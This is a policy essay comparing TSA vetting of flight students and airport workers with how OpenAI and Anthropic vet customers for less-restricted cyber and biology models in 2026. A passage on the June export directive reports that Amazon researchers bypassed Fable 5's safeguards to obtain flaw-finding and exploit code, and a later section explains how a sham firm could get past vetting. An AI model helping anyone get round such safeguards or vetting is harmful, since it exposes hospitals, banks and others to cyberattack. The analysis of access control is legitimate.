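After the September 11 attacks, Congress ordered checks on foreigners who wanted to learn to fly larger aircraft. In 2003 it extended the checks to small aircraft and made TSA responsible for them. TSA calls the scheme the Flight Training Security Program. The current rules, which TSA revised in 2024, are in part 1552 of the federal transport security regulations.

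A foreign student applies to TSA before training starts, even if she is a permanent resident of the United States. She submits her fingerprints, passport details and immigration details, and TSA checks them against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law normally gives TSA 30 days to object, or five days for some applicants, such as pilots already licensed to fly large aircraft. When the student arrives, the school sends TSA her photograph, which makes it harder for someone else to take her place. If TSA later decides she is a threat, the school must stop teaching her immediately.

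Before 2024, TSA reassessed students for each new course. An assessment is now valid for up to five years, although schools must still tell TSA about each course. Every school must also name a security coordinator and train its staff to recognise suspicious behaviour. That training might matter as much as the government's checks, since instructors were the ones who noticed Moussaoui.

US citizens need only prove their citizenship. The rules also exempt foreign military pilots endorsed by the US Department of Defense, and they don't cover classroom teaching, demonstration flights or simulators on home computers. TSA checks people who hold or apply for pilot certificates against the terrorist watchlist, but an American can take lessons before that check.

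The military exemption relies on the Pentagon and the student's own government to vet him properly. In December 2019 a Saudi air force officer training at a US Navy base in Pensacola, Florida, shot and killed three sailors. The FBI later found evidence on his phones that he had been in contact with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and had adopted extremist views years before he arrived.

### Students the checks missed

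GAO examined the programme in 2012. TSA had compared its own records with a list of more than 25,000 foreigners who had applied for US pilot certificates between 2006 and 2011. Some names were not in TSA's database, so TSA had apparently never vetted them. Others were in the database, but TSA had not cleared them to train. GAO did not publish the numbers, so the share of applicants in either group is unknown.

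GAO also described a flight school near Boston where TSA had approved 25 foreign students who had no right to be in the country. Eight had entered illegally and 17 had overstayed their permitted time. Three of the eight already held US pilot certificates. These violations did not make them terrorists, but TSA was supposed to check their immigration status. The 2012 findings predate the current rules, which give TSA better electronic records.

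Even a flawless American programme would not cover flight schools abroad. Cholo Abdi Abdullah, a Kenyan working for the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, trained as a pilot in the Philippines between 2017 and 2019 while he researched how to hijack an airliner and crash it into an American building. Philippine police arrested him before he could attempt the attack, and a New York jury convicted him in 2024. Similarly, an attacker refused by one AI company can try another or download an open-weight model.

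### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme had three levels in May 2026, according to the company's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malicious software and checking that fixes worked. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive, for *penetration testing* (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

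OpenAI illustrated the difference with two requests. The first asked for an *exploit*, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, in this case one that was already public. The second asked the model to try the exploit on a live website.

| | GPT-5.5, standard | GPT-5.5 with trusted access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Write the exploit** | Refused, with an offer of safer help such as a version scanner | Wrote it, along with a vulnerable server to test it on | No example given |
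| **Run it on a live site** | No example given | Refused, with an offer of safer checks | Wrote a program to do it and tested that on a local server |

The second request named a website but included no evidence that the user had permission to attack it, so OpenAI was relying on its vetting of the user. At the middle level, OpenAI still blocked users from stealing passwords, spreading malicious software and attacking other people's systems.

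The first GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly more capable than GPT-5.5, but a June update improved it. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the updated model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. After that, applicants for the top level were asking for a more capable model as well as fewer refusals.

In August OpenAI renamed the two restricted levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Many defenders had been complaining of high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue removed the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model of the time, and Red added a new specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each one completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login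 or chaining several exploits together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Approval for Blue made almost no difference on these requests, because the model itself refused them even without the filters. Blue probably helps far more with everyday defensive work, which the test did not cover. But an attacker mistakenly approved for Red would gain much more than one mistakenly approved for Blue, so OpenAI should spend most of its reviewers' time on Red.

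OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026) introduced a stronger specialist model on 5 November. Approval for Red does not include it, so organisations have to apply for it separately. According to OpenAI, by late November Blue no longer reduced refusals on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A customer whose approval had not changed therefore faced tighter restrictions on a newer model. Similarly, pilots need a separate qualification for each type of large jet.

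Individuals can apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as exceptions. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that an organisation first fills in an intake form. Persona, an identity-verification company, then checks the business, and OpenAI reviews whether the applicant is suitable. Approved customers may use Daybreak only for internal security work. Companies that want to build it into services for others apply to a separate partner programme.

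### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic began by choosing the users itself. It released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which started with roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and health care. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The early partners had already used the model to find over 10,000 serious flaws.

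This way of choosing favours organisations that badly need protection, and it is hard for an impostor to exploit because nobody can quickly set up a fake national power company. But it does not show whether every employee of the real company is trustworthy, and it leaves out most of the people who defend computers. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 partners would be one in a thousand. If each review took four hours, vetting all 200,000 would keep about 440 people busy for a year.

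Anthropic has tried to reduce the number of people who need vetting. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from letting users prompt the model directly. Customers can instead use a product that runs the model in the background and returns only a suggested repair or a security alert, much as airline passengers can travel without learning to fly. This lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since a list of flaws in widely used software is also useful to an attacker.

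Organisations that need direct access can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program had one level until October 2026, when Anthropic replaced that level with three and added Mythos models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). A US government directive had made those models temporarily unavailable that summer.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
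|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Typical applicant** | A security team, or a volunteer who maintains free software | A penetration-testing firm | A team that tests power grids, bank transfer networks or flight operating systems |
| **Main evidence** | Identity and a description of the work | The same, and proof of a record in security testing | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
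| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. A company's in-house team must show that the company runs a serious security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply professional certificates, published work or an edited test report. Government teams face similar requirements.

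An established testing firm may need only one item, such as an official accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval. A credit for finding a flaw proves less than it used to, because the firm could have used an AI model to find it.

In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request that states a malicious purpose. The last ban will catch only careless attackers. The others are more useful because they apply to actions, whatever explanation the user gives.

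A firm that wants the separate approval for client work must apply for each service or product, describe how it operates, and name a company officer who takes responsibility for it. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. It may remove a firm that serves clients without this approval.

### Biology programmes

Both companies run separate programmes for biology, and Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place for users approved for cybersecurity work. That makes sense because a penetration tester has no particular reason to study biological viruses.

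OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. Applicants must prove their identity, their connection to the organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. The proposed research must also fit the organisation's mission, a test that a vaccine institute seeking help with vaccine design would pass much more easily than an advertising agency would.

The organisation also promises to have channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees the access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access.

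A second scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, serves selected institutions that already have contracts with the company. Their researchers get more detailed answers on subjects with both helpful and harmful uses, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons.

Anthropic has been slower to open its strongest models to biologists. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, its public Fable models blocked professional biology and drug development, so researchers had to use less capable models. Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants in a Mythos programme it was developing with the US government. In September, IntuitionLabs, a software company that serves drug firms, described the programme as invitation-only. By the release of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic was telling life scientists they could apply.

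IntuitionLabs also reports that after Anthropic changed its classifiers in August, about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model. If the new classifiers still catch dangerous requests, the change will have helped more honest scientists than any vetting programme could, because scientists didn't have to apply to benefit from it.

### Checking identity from a distance

An individual who applies to Anthropic's cyber programme needs a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic also asks some ordinary users for identification. *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, a note from the research and advisory firm Forrester, says that a routine check or an attempt to use certain features can trigger the request. Persona handles these checks too, so an impostor who learned to fool its methods at one company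 might be able to fool them at the other.

OpenAI runs a similar check on organisations that use its API. Its *API organization verification* lists common reasons for failure, including expired or altered documents, screenshots of documents, and a portrait that doesn't match the selfie. These rules stop people who have only a picture of someone else's passport, but they are weaker against someone who pays a real person to sit in front of the camera or who has a good enough forgery. TSA has an advantage here because it takes a flight student's fingerprints, and an instructor sees the student in person at every lesson.

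Forrester expects identity checks to deter some attackers and make it easier to link accounts held by the same person. It also expects some users to leave for rivals that don't check identity, or to run models on their own machines. Those who leave will include attackers, who have the strongest reason to avoid giving their names.

### A small testing firm applies

A hypothetical penetration-testing firm with five staff wants Red Team Access from Anthropic under the rules for smaller firms. It is three years old, has no official accreditation, and has never been publicly credited with finding a flaw.

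The owner gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and verifies her own identity. The firm must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services. At least two testers need certificates in offensive security. One common certificate, the OSCP, requires candidates to break into practice computers during an exam. The firm also supplies an edited contract, an edited test report or a client's reference, dated within the past 12 months. It declares that it runs background checks on staff and meets Anthropic's rules on logins and devices.

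| Evidence | Identity | Competence | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration number and owner's photo ID | Strong | None | None |
| A year or more in business | Some | Little | Slight; a sham firm would have to wait |
| Two certified testers | Some, if the issuer confirms the names | Strong | None |
| Recent contract or test report | Some | Some | Slight |
| Client's reference | Some | Some | Some, if the client is genuine |
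| Declaration about background checks | None | None | Slight |

The firm can prove its identity and its skill at breaking into computers, but it can offer much less evidence of what it will do next. The best evidence of intent is the client's reference, because it shows that someone trusted the testers with real systems and was satisfied afterwards. Yet the reference is optional, and the firm could submit an edited test report instead. Anthropic could improve the process with little effort by requiring a reference and confirming it with the client.

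Requiring a certificate of competence reduces the harm from mistaken approvals, even though the certificate proves that its holder can already carry out an attack. The requirement turns away beginners, who stand to gain more from a powerful model than experts who could do much of the work unaided. This reasoning becomes weaker as models improve, because they may also let experts do things that no person could do alone.

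If approvals meet their target times, the owner could have Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks. She would then need about another week for approval to use Red Team Access on her clients' systems, where she does all her work.

A flight student faces almost the opposite test:

| | Foreign flight student | Small testing firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Passport, fingerprints, photograph on arrival | Photo ID, company records |
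| **Competence** | None needed to begin | Certificates and recent work |
| **Intent** | Criminal record, terrorist watchlist | Client's reference, declarations |
| **Who decides** | TSA | Anthropic |

TSA can look for signs of bad intent in records that no AI company can search. TSA mostly doesn't ask for evidence of a legitimate purpose, but Anthropic does. Atta would have had trouble justifying his airliner training if anyone had asked him for an employer's letter, though many honest students also pay for training before they have a job. The two sets of checks would be stronger together, and Specialized Access comes closest to combining them because US officials take part in each review.

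### Honest applicants who cannot qualify

An independent researcher cannot apply for the higher tiers of either programme, even if she is as skilled and honest as anyone at a testing firm. A firm founded six months ago cannot use Anthropic's route for small firms. Talented people in countries where certificates are expensive are also at a disadvantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the wider concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders can compete.

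Verification mistakes add to the problem. In August 2026, OpenAI withdrew some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. At the time, it allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff could not overrule a result. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue, re-verification now says ineligible* (2026), a user said he had used Blue for more than a month, lost it because of the fault and then failed the new check. In another, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user reported passing the identity check and still being refused. These are unconfirmed accounts from people with a grievance, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to refuse them.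 But without an explanation or an appeal, an honest applicant cannot correct an error, whereas an airport worker can at least see her criminal record and dispute it.

The companies can reply that they rarely exclude anyone completely. Individuals can get the lowest tier, and Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it considers the rest. It also lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to defenders such as local governments, community banks and maintainers of free software, but a subsidy doesn't help a volunteer who fails verification. A better remedy would be to let an established organisation, such as a university or a software foundation, sponsor an individual for a specific project and accept some responsibility for that person's conduct.

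### Sham firms and second attempts

A patient criminal could meet many of the requirements without falsifying anything. He could buy a company that is several years old, hire two certified testers who know nothing of his plans, and carry out a few ordinary tests for real clients. He could also have a friend pose as a satisfied client, as applicants for airport jobs in the 1990s had accomplices vouch for made-up jobs.

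Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry or the page of a certificate's issuer, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This makes deception slower and more expensive, and forces anyone attempting it to leave records and involve other people who might talk. It will deter a thief who wants quick money, but it is less of an obstacle to a foreign intelligence service, which has plenty of time and money and may already own suitable companies.

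Letting applicants try again is fairer but less secure. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a sham firm one time in 20. If the firm can apply ten times and each review is independent, its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. OpenAI's ban on retries would have kept it at 5%, but would also have shut out honest people who failed because of a blurred photograph or a software fault. A sensible compromise is to allow appeals but show the reviewer every earlier application, so that a firm whose story keeps changing attracts more suspicion each time.

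### Real names and bad intentions

The September 11 pilots show most clearly why a verified identity doesn't prove good intentions. A selfie check would have confirmed Atta's identity, and Hanjour could have shown a genuine US pilot's licence as proof of competence. Only information about their connections to al-Qaeda, or close attention to what they wanted to learn, might have stopped them.

Knowing a customer's real name still makes a ban harder to evade, because the person cannot just open another account with a new email address. It also gives the police someone to look for. Most people who attack computers want to stay free, so the risk of arrest deters them more than it deters a hijacker who expects to die, but it does little to deter someone whose own government protects him.

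It is still unclear how often approved users turn out to be dangerous. The two companies' programme pages give no figures for applications, approvals, refusals or removals for abuse. The best-known failure, the forum members' access to Mythos Preview in April, did not involve a false application. The evidence that access helps defenders is better. OpenAI reports that a project pairing its models with expert reviewers has produced 661 fixes for free software, and that maintainers have accepted 458 of them.

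An outside auditor could run a check similar to an airport's reverse audit, comparing every account that has reduced safeguards with the programmes' approvals on file. The auditor could then try to confirm from scratch the evidence provided by a random sample of approved firms. Publishing the results would show how many applicants had got through without proper checks, which the two companies' customers and critics currently can't tell.

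## Deciding who vets and who has the final say

The US government, the airport and the employer each make part of the decision about whether a baggage handler gets her badge, and each knows something about her that the others don't. AI developers chose their own customers until June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models and then began approving some customers itself.

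### Three decisions behind one badge

TSA sets the minimum standard and checks each worker against the watchlist and immigration records. The airport judges the worker's criminal record and issues the badge, although an airline can judge the records of its own staff and certify the result. The employer vouches that the worker needs to be there.

TSA, the airport and the contractor can each stop an application. TSA may find no link to terrorism, but the airport can still refuse the applicant over a bribery conviction. A contractor can decline to vouch for someone with a clean record because the job is in an office. Airports can also set stricter rules than TSA's, so two airports may reach different decisions about the same person.

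### What a refused worker can do

An applicant's remedy depends on who refused her. If the FBI's record is wrong, she can have it corrected. If the airport applied a stricter policy of its own, she has to take that up with the airport. If her employer won't vouch for her, federal security rules give her no appeal.

TSA's own refusals follow a more complicated process. Its fullest published procedure, in part 1515 of the federal transport security regulations, covers groups such as port workers, lorry drivers who carry hazardous materials, and some air cargo staff. TSA first sends the applicant its initial decision and the reasons for it. She has 60 days to reply or to ask for the documents behind the decision, although TSA withholds anything classified. If TSA confirms a refusal that rests on intelligence, she can ask an administrative law judge, who hears disputes with government agencies,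 to review it. She can then appeal to a senior TSA official, and finally to a federal appeals court.

A *waiver* is for someone whose record is accurate. A port worker with a robbery conviction can ask TSA to overlook it, and TSA considers the circumstances of the crime, whether he has paid compensation and any other evidence that he is no longer a danger. TSA cannot grant a waiver for the most serious crimes, such as espionage and treason.

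Airport workers have less recourse than port workers. TSA assesses them under a restricted directive, so the steps are harder to look up, and the airport rule has no waiver for someone convicted of a listed crime. In 2016 Congress told TSA to give airport workers appeals and waivers like those for port workers. In the same law, Congress asked for the 15-year window that TSA has been slow to adopt.

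### How responsibility gets lost

Dividing a decision among several parties works only if each knows what the others are relying on. DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Oversight of the Airport Badging Process Needs Improvement* (2011) describes a case where they didn't. Auditors examined about 1.2 million active badges at 359 airports. Details that TSA needed for vetting were missing or inconsistent in the records of 95,961 people, more than one badge holder in ten. Some of these people had badges without a complete TSA assessment.

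A clerk at the airport typed in each applicant's details, and a clearinghouse run by the airport executives' association passed them to TSA. Officials at the 12 airports the auditors visited did not know what happened to the data after that, or realise that a typing error could let the wrong person through. If a clerk enters a birth year of 1965 as 1956, TSA may clear somebody who doesn't exist, and the airport will then give a badge to an applicant TSA has not checked.

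Three airports issued badges to the same man but recorded different birthplaces for him: the United Kingdom, Ukraine and the United States. All three had a copy of his passport, which gave his birthplace as the United Kingdom. They issued the badges even though TSA could not properly check him against immigration records. Another airport still listed a working dog as an active badge holder.

TSA would have had difficulty noticing any of this. When the auditors asked TSA for lists of badge holders from 280 badge offices, it referred the auditors to the airports, and only 193 supplied the lists in time. TSA's inspectors did not always have access to the clearinghouse's records. One inspector relied on an interview to conclude that an airport was handling lost badges correctly, without checking enough of the written declarations.

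Airports were treating a clearance from TSA as proof that nothing was wrong, while TSA was relying on the airports to send it accurate details. Vetting has changed since 2011, and a wrong birthplace on file doesn't mean that someone is dangerous.

The airport with the fewest errors among those visited had at least two employees handle every application. TSA's directive recommended, but did not require, that different people collect the data, authorise the badge and issue it. An AI developer could easily adopt the same separation by having one reviewer gather a customer's evidence and another approve the account.

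### The executive order and the June directive

At the start of 2026, the US government had little formal role in deciding who could use an AI model. In May, it signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with developers. Under the scheme, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, let the government test it for up to 30 days,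 and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The 30 days come before release to those partners, although some press accounts place them before the public release.

Trump's executive order on AI expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck said the president could hardly have gone further without Congress, because existing national security laws offered no obvious basis for making companies submit their models.

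Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before officials had designed the scheme. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent it an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone.

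The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own, much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stands to benefit from that conclusion, but Alex Stamos, then at the security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed.

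According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so officials may have known more than they disclosed. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return quickly (InfoQ, 2026).

### Customers approved by the government

On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it was the version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic knew who the Mythos customers were, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

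OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day. It had planned an open launch but began with about 20 customers at the government's request. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

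Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of the two models no longer needed a licence. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which also ended the restriction on foreigners inside the United States. The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

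OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration agreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named Lutnick among the officials involved, according to Quartz (2026).

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official told CNBC that the administration did not provide approvals. Both accounts might be true if the administration only makes requests, but a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best models will probably treat a request as an instruction. If no official admits to making the decision, a customer who is refused access has nobody to appeal to.

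### The rules in December 2026

The June export controls are gone, leaving only the executive order's voluntary scheme. Officials finished the scheme in August, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the scheme comes from people who attended meetings about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open-weight models, although nobody can withdraw those after release. During the government's 30-day review, a model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Several officials and agencies share the review.

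A developer can therefore release a model without a federal licence, but it can't look up whether the government expects to see the model first. The Commerce Department could also try export controls again. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the June directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

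Anthropic has also promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, let them test the safeguards, and tell them about significant jailbreaks. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations after the November elections and advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. A promise to one part of government can become awkward when another part asks whether the company kept it.

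For most customers, the developers' own programmes still decide. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and vets applicants for Mythos 5.2. Compared with an airport badge, the work falls to fewer parties:

| Task | Airport badge | Restricted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| **Set the standard** | Congress and TSA | The developer; the NSA decides which models the federal scheme covers |
| **Search government intelligence** | TSA | No routine search that either company describes, though US officials help review Specialized Access |
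| **Judge criminal records** | Airport or airline | The customer, which declares that it checks its staff |
| **Vouch for need** | Employer | The customer |
| **Grant and cancel access** | Airport | The developer |
| **Hear appeals** | TSA and the courts for some workers; the FBI or police for wrong records | The developer, if anyone |

The customer appears twice in the right-hand column, and nobody listed there is responsible for checking what the customer declares. An airport employer also vouches for its own workers, but TSA and the airport check each worker separately.

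### Who should decide

One argument for government control is that officials can search intelligence records that companies can't, which might show that an applicant is a front. They can also require every developer to meet the same standard. A developer earns money from each customer it approves and may be slow to admit that a jailbreak is serious, while much of the damage from a cyberattack would fall on hospitals, banks and other outsiders.

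Developers know their own systems better and can act faster. Anthropic could compare the Amazon technique with what other models do and train a classifier to detect it. It can also cut off one account without affecting the others, whereas the June directive removed a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people used.

Government expertise didn't settle the matter in June. The Commerce Department contains both the bureau that issued the directive and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. According to Anthropic, researchers at the center examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department restricted a model whose safeguards another part rated highly. The badge offices had a similar problem in 2011, when a clerk could have a man's passport on file while TSA was using the wrong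 birthplace for him.

Both companies complied but objected. OpenAI said government approval of customers should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and defenders who needed them. It wanted a repeatable process for future releases, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic accepted a larger role for government, saying officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that made the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the June directive had not met that standard.

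Some outside critics were more worried about favouritism. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, summed up the approval of customers as "No law. No process. No oversight." *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives the hypothetical example of the White House granting early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic one. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a security risk. The institute accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the June action may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

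The institute and Anthropic therefore want much the same thing, a power to stop releases that is governed by public rules. The classified test makes this harder because, as The Next Web points out, companies can't publicly challenge thresholds that nobody outside government can see. TSA has dealt with a similar problem for years. Under part 1515, it withholds secret information, tells the applicant what it can, and lets a judge review a refusal based on intelligence. Similarly, the government could give a developer an unclassified summary of its concern, and a judge could review the full evidence within days.

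Aviation's division of work would also work for deciding which customers get access. Officials would check names and companies against intelligence and return a pass or fail, as some researchers have proposed for AI companies' staff. The developer would judge competence and purpose and control the account, and each customer would vouch for the people it adds. Either the developer or the government could suspend access immediately, but whichever did so would have to take responsibility for the decision by name and give the customer a way to contest it. The drawback is delay, because even a one-week wait for a name check would slow Anthropic's lowest tier, where the company aims to answer in two days. Such checks therefore make most sense for the higher tiers.

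### Nationality as a test

Aviation authorities also ask about nationality, but mostly to decide which records to search. Foreigners can work at US airports if they have the right to work in the country, and they can learn to fly once TSA has checked them. Under the June directive, nationality alone decided the outcome.

Such a rule does catch some attackers. None of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 was American, so a ban on foreigners at flight schools would have kept out all four hijacker pilots. A similar ban at Google would have excluded Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and engineer convicted of stealing the company's AI secrets.

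A nationality rule also misses many threats. The ground agent who took an aircraft in 2018 and the mechanic whom prosecutors charged in 2019 were both US citizens. The North Korean who got a job at KnowBe4 had stolen an American's identity, so he would have passed a nationality check. Foreign spies have the strongest reason to use a false identity, so the rule works best against foreigners who aren't trying to deceive anyone.

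Suppose a model has a million users, 400,000 of them foreign, and 100 users are planning attacks, 80 of whom are foreign. A perfectly enforced ban on foreign users would stop 80 attackers and shut out 399,920 honest people. If half of the foreign attackers obtained American identities, the ban would stop only 40 and still shut out the same number of honest people. The 40 it stopped could then turn to another model. With Fable 5, if Anthropic's tests were right, they could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 and got the same result.

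An airport can apply the test because applicants bring their documents to a desk and TSA checks their status, though the man with three recorded birthplaces shows that this can go wrong. Anthropic had no comparable check for most of its users. An internet address suggests which country someone is in, but not their citizenship. A US driving licence doesn't prove citizenship either, so an identity check that accepts one could still fail to establish it.

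Checking users' nationality is even harder with business customers, because one API key may serve a hospital's whole staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a company might have to control every internal tool and automated agent that sends work to a restricted model, in case a foreign employee is using one of them. US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. That rule exempts permanent residents, but Anthropic's summary of the directive doesn't include such an exemption.

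The ban also applied to people whose help the government had reason to want, such as Project Glasswing's partners abroad. Any foreign engineers working to fix Fable's safeguards lost access to the model.

In a small programme where each user shows a passport, a developer could reasonably ask for nationality and use it to decide which country's records to search. For a public model, the rule the government adopted on 26 June was far easier to apply, because the government approved organisations and Anthropic already knew which organisation held each Mythos account.

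## Checking cleared people and their requests each time

Many airports search workers who have already passed every background check, because a check of a worker's past can't show what she is carrying in her bag today. AI developers have a similar reason to examine each customer request, even from customers they have approved.

### The Atlanta gun smugglers

In 2014 Eugene Harvey was a baggage handler for Delta Air Lines in Atlanta, and his badge let him into the secure parts of the airport. His partner, Mark Henry, had worked for Delta until 2010 and knew the weak points. *Schumer, Thompson Demand TSA Require All Airports Develop Comprehensive Screening Process*, from the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office, describes their method. Henry gave Harvey a bag of guns outside the airport, then went through the passenger checkpoint without it. Harvey carried the bag in through an employee entrance,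 where nobody searched him. They met on the other side, where Henry paid Harvey, took the bag back and flew to New York with the guns in his hand luggage.

The two men arranged each meeting by text message and met in places such as toilets and food courts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former baggage handler sentenced for smuggling loaded firearms onto aircraft*. A third man sold the guns in New York. The last batch, on 10 December, contained 18 guns, seven of them loaded.

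Brooklyn prosecutors counted 17 trips in seven months and 153 guns, an average of nine per trip, but KSL's *2 accused in case of smuggled guns on 20 flights* cites an affidavit that mentions at least five flights, and the Justice Department says Harvey trafficked 135 guns. The lower gun count may leave out the last load, since that load was 18 guns, exactly the difference between the two totals.

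An undercover agent in New York bought a gun from one of Henry's accomplices, according to Associated Press' *Georgia Airline Worker Arrested in Gun Smuggling Plot*. Nothing at the airport had exposed the smugglers. After police arrested Henry, investigators used his phone, airport video and security records to identify Harvey. Harvey pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received 30 months in federal prison, to run alongside a five-year New York sentence.

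Bringing in the guns was illegal, but no rule required anyone to look for them. Pilots and flight attendants had to pass through metal detectors, but most of the people who loaded, cleaned and repaired aircraft did not. Continuous vetting would not have helped, because it relies on FBI notices of arrests, which arrive only after the police have caught the worker.

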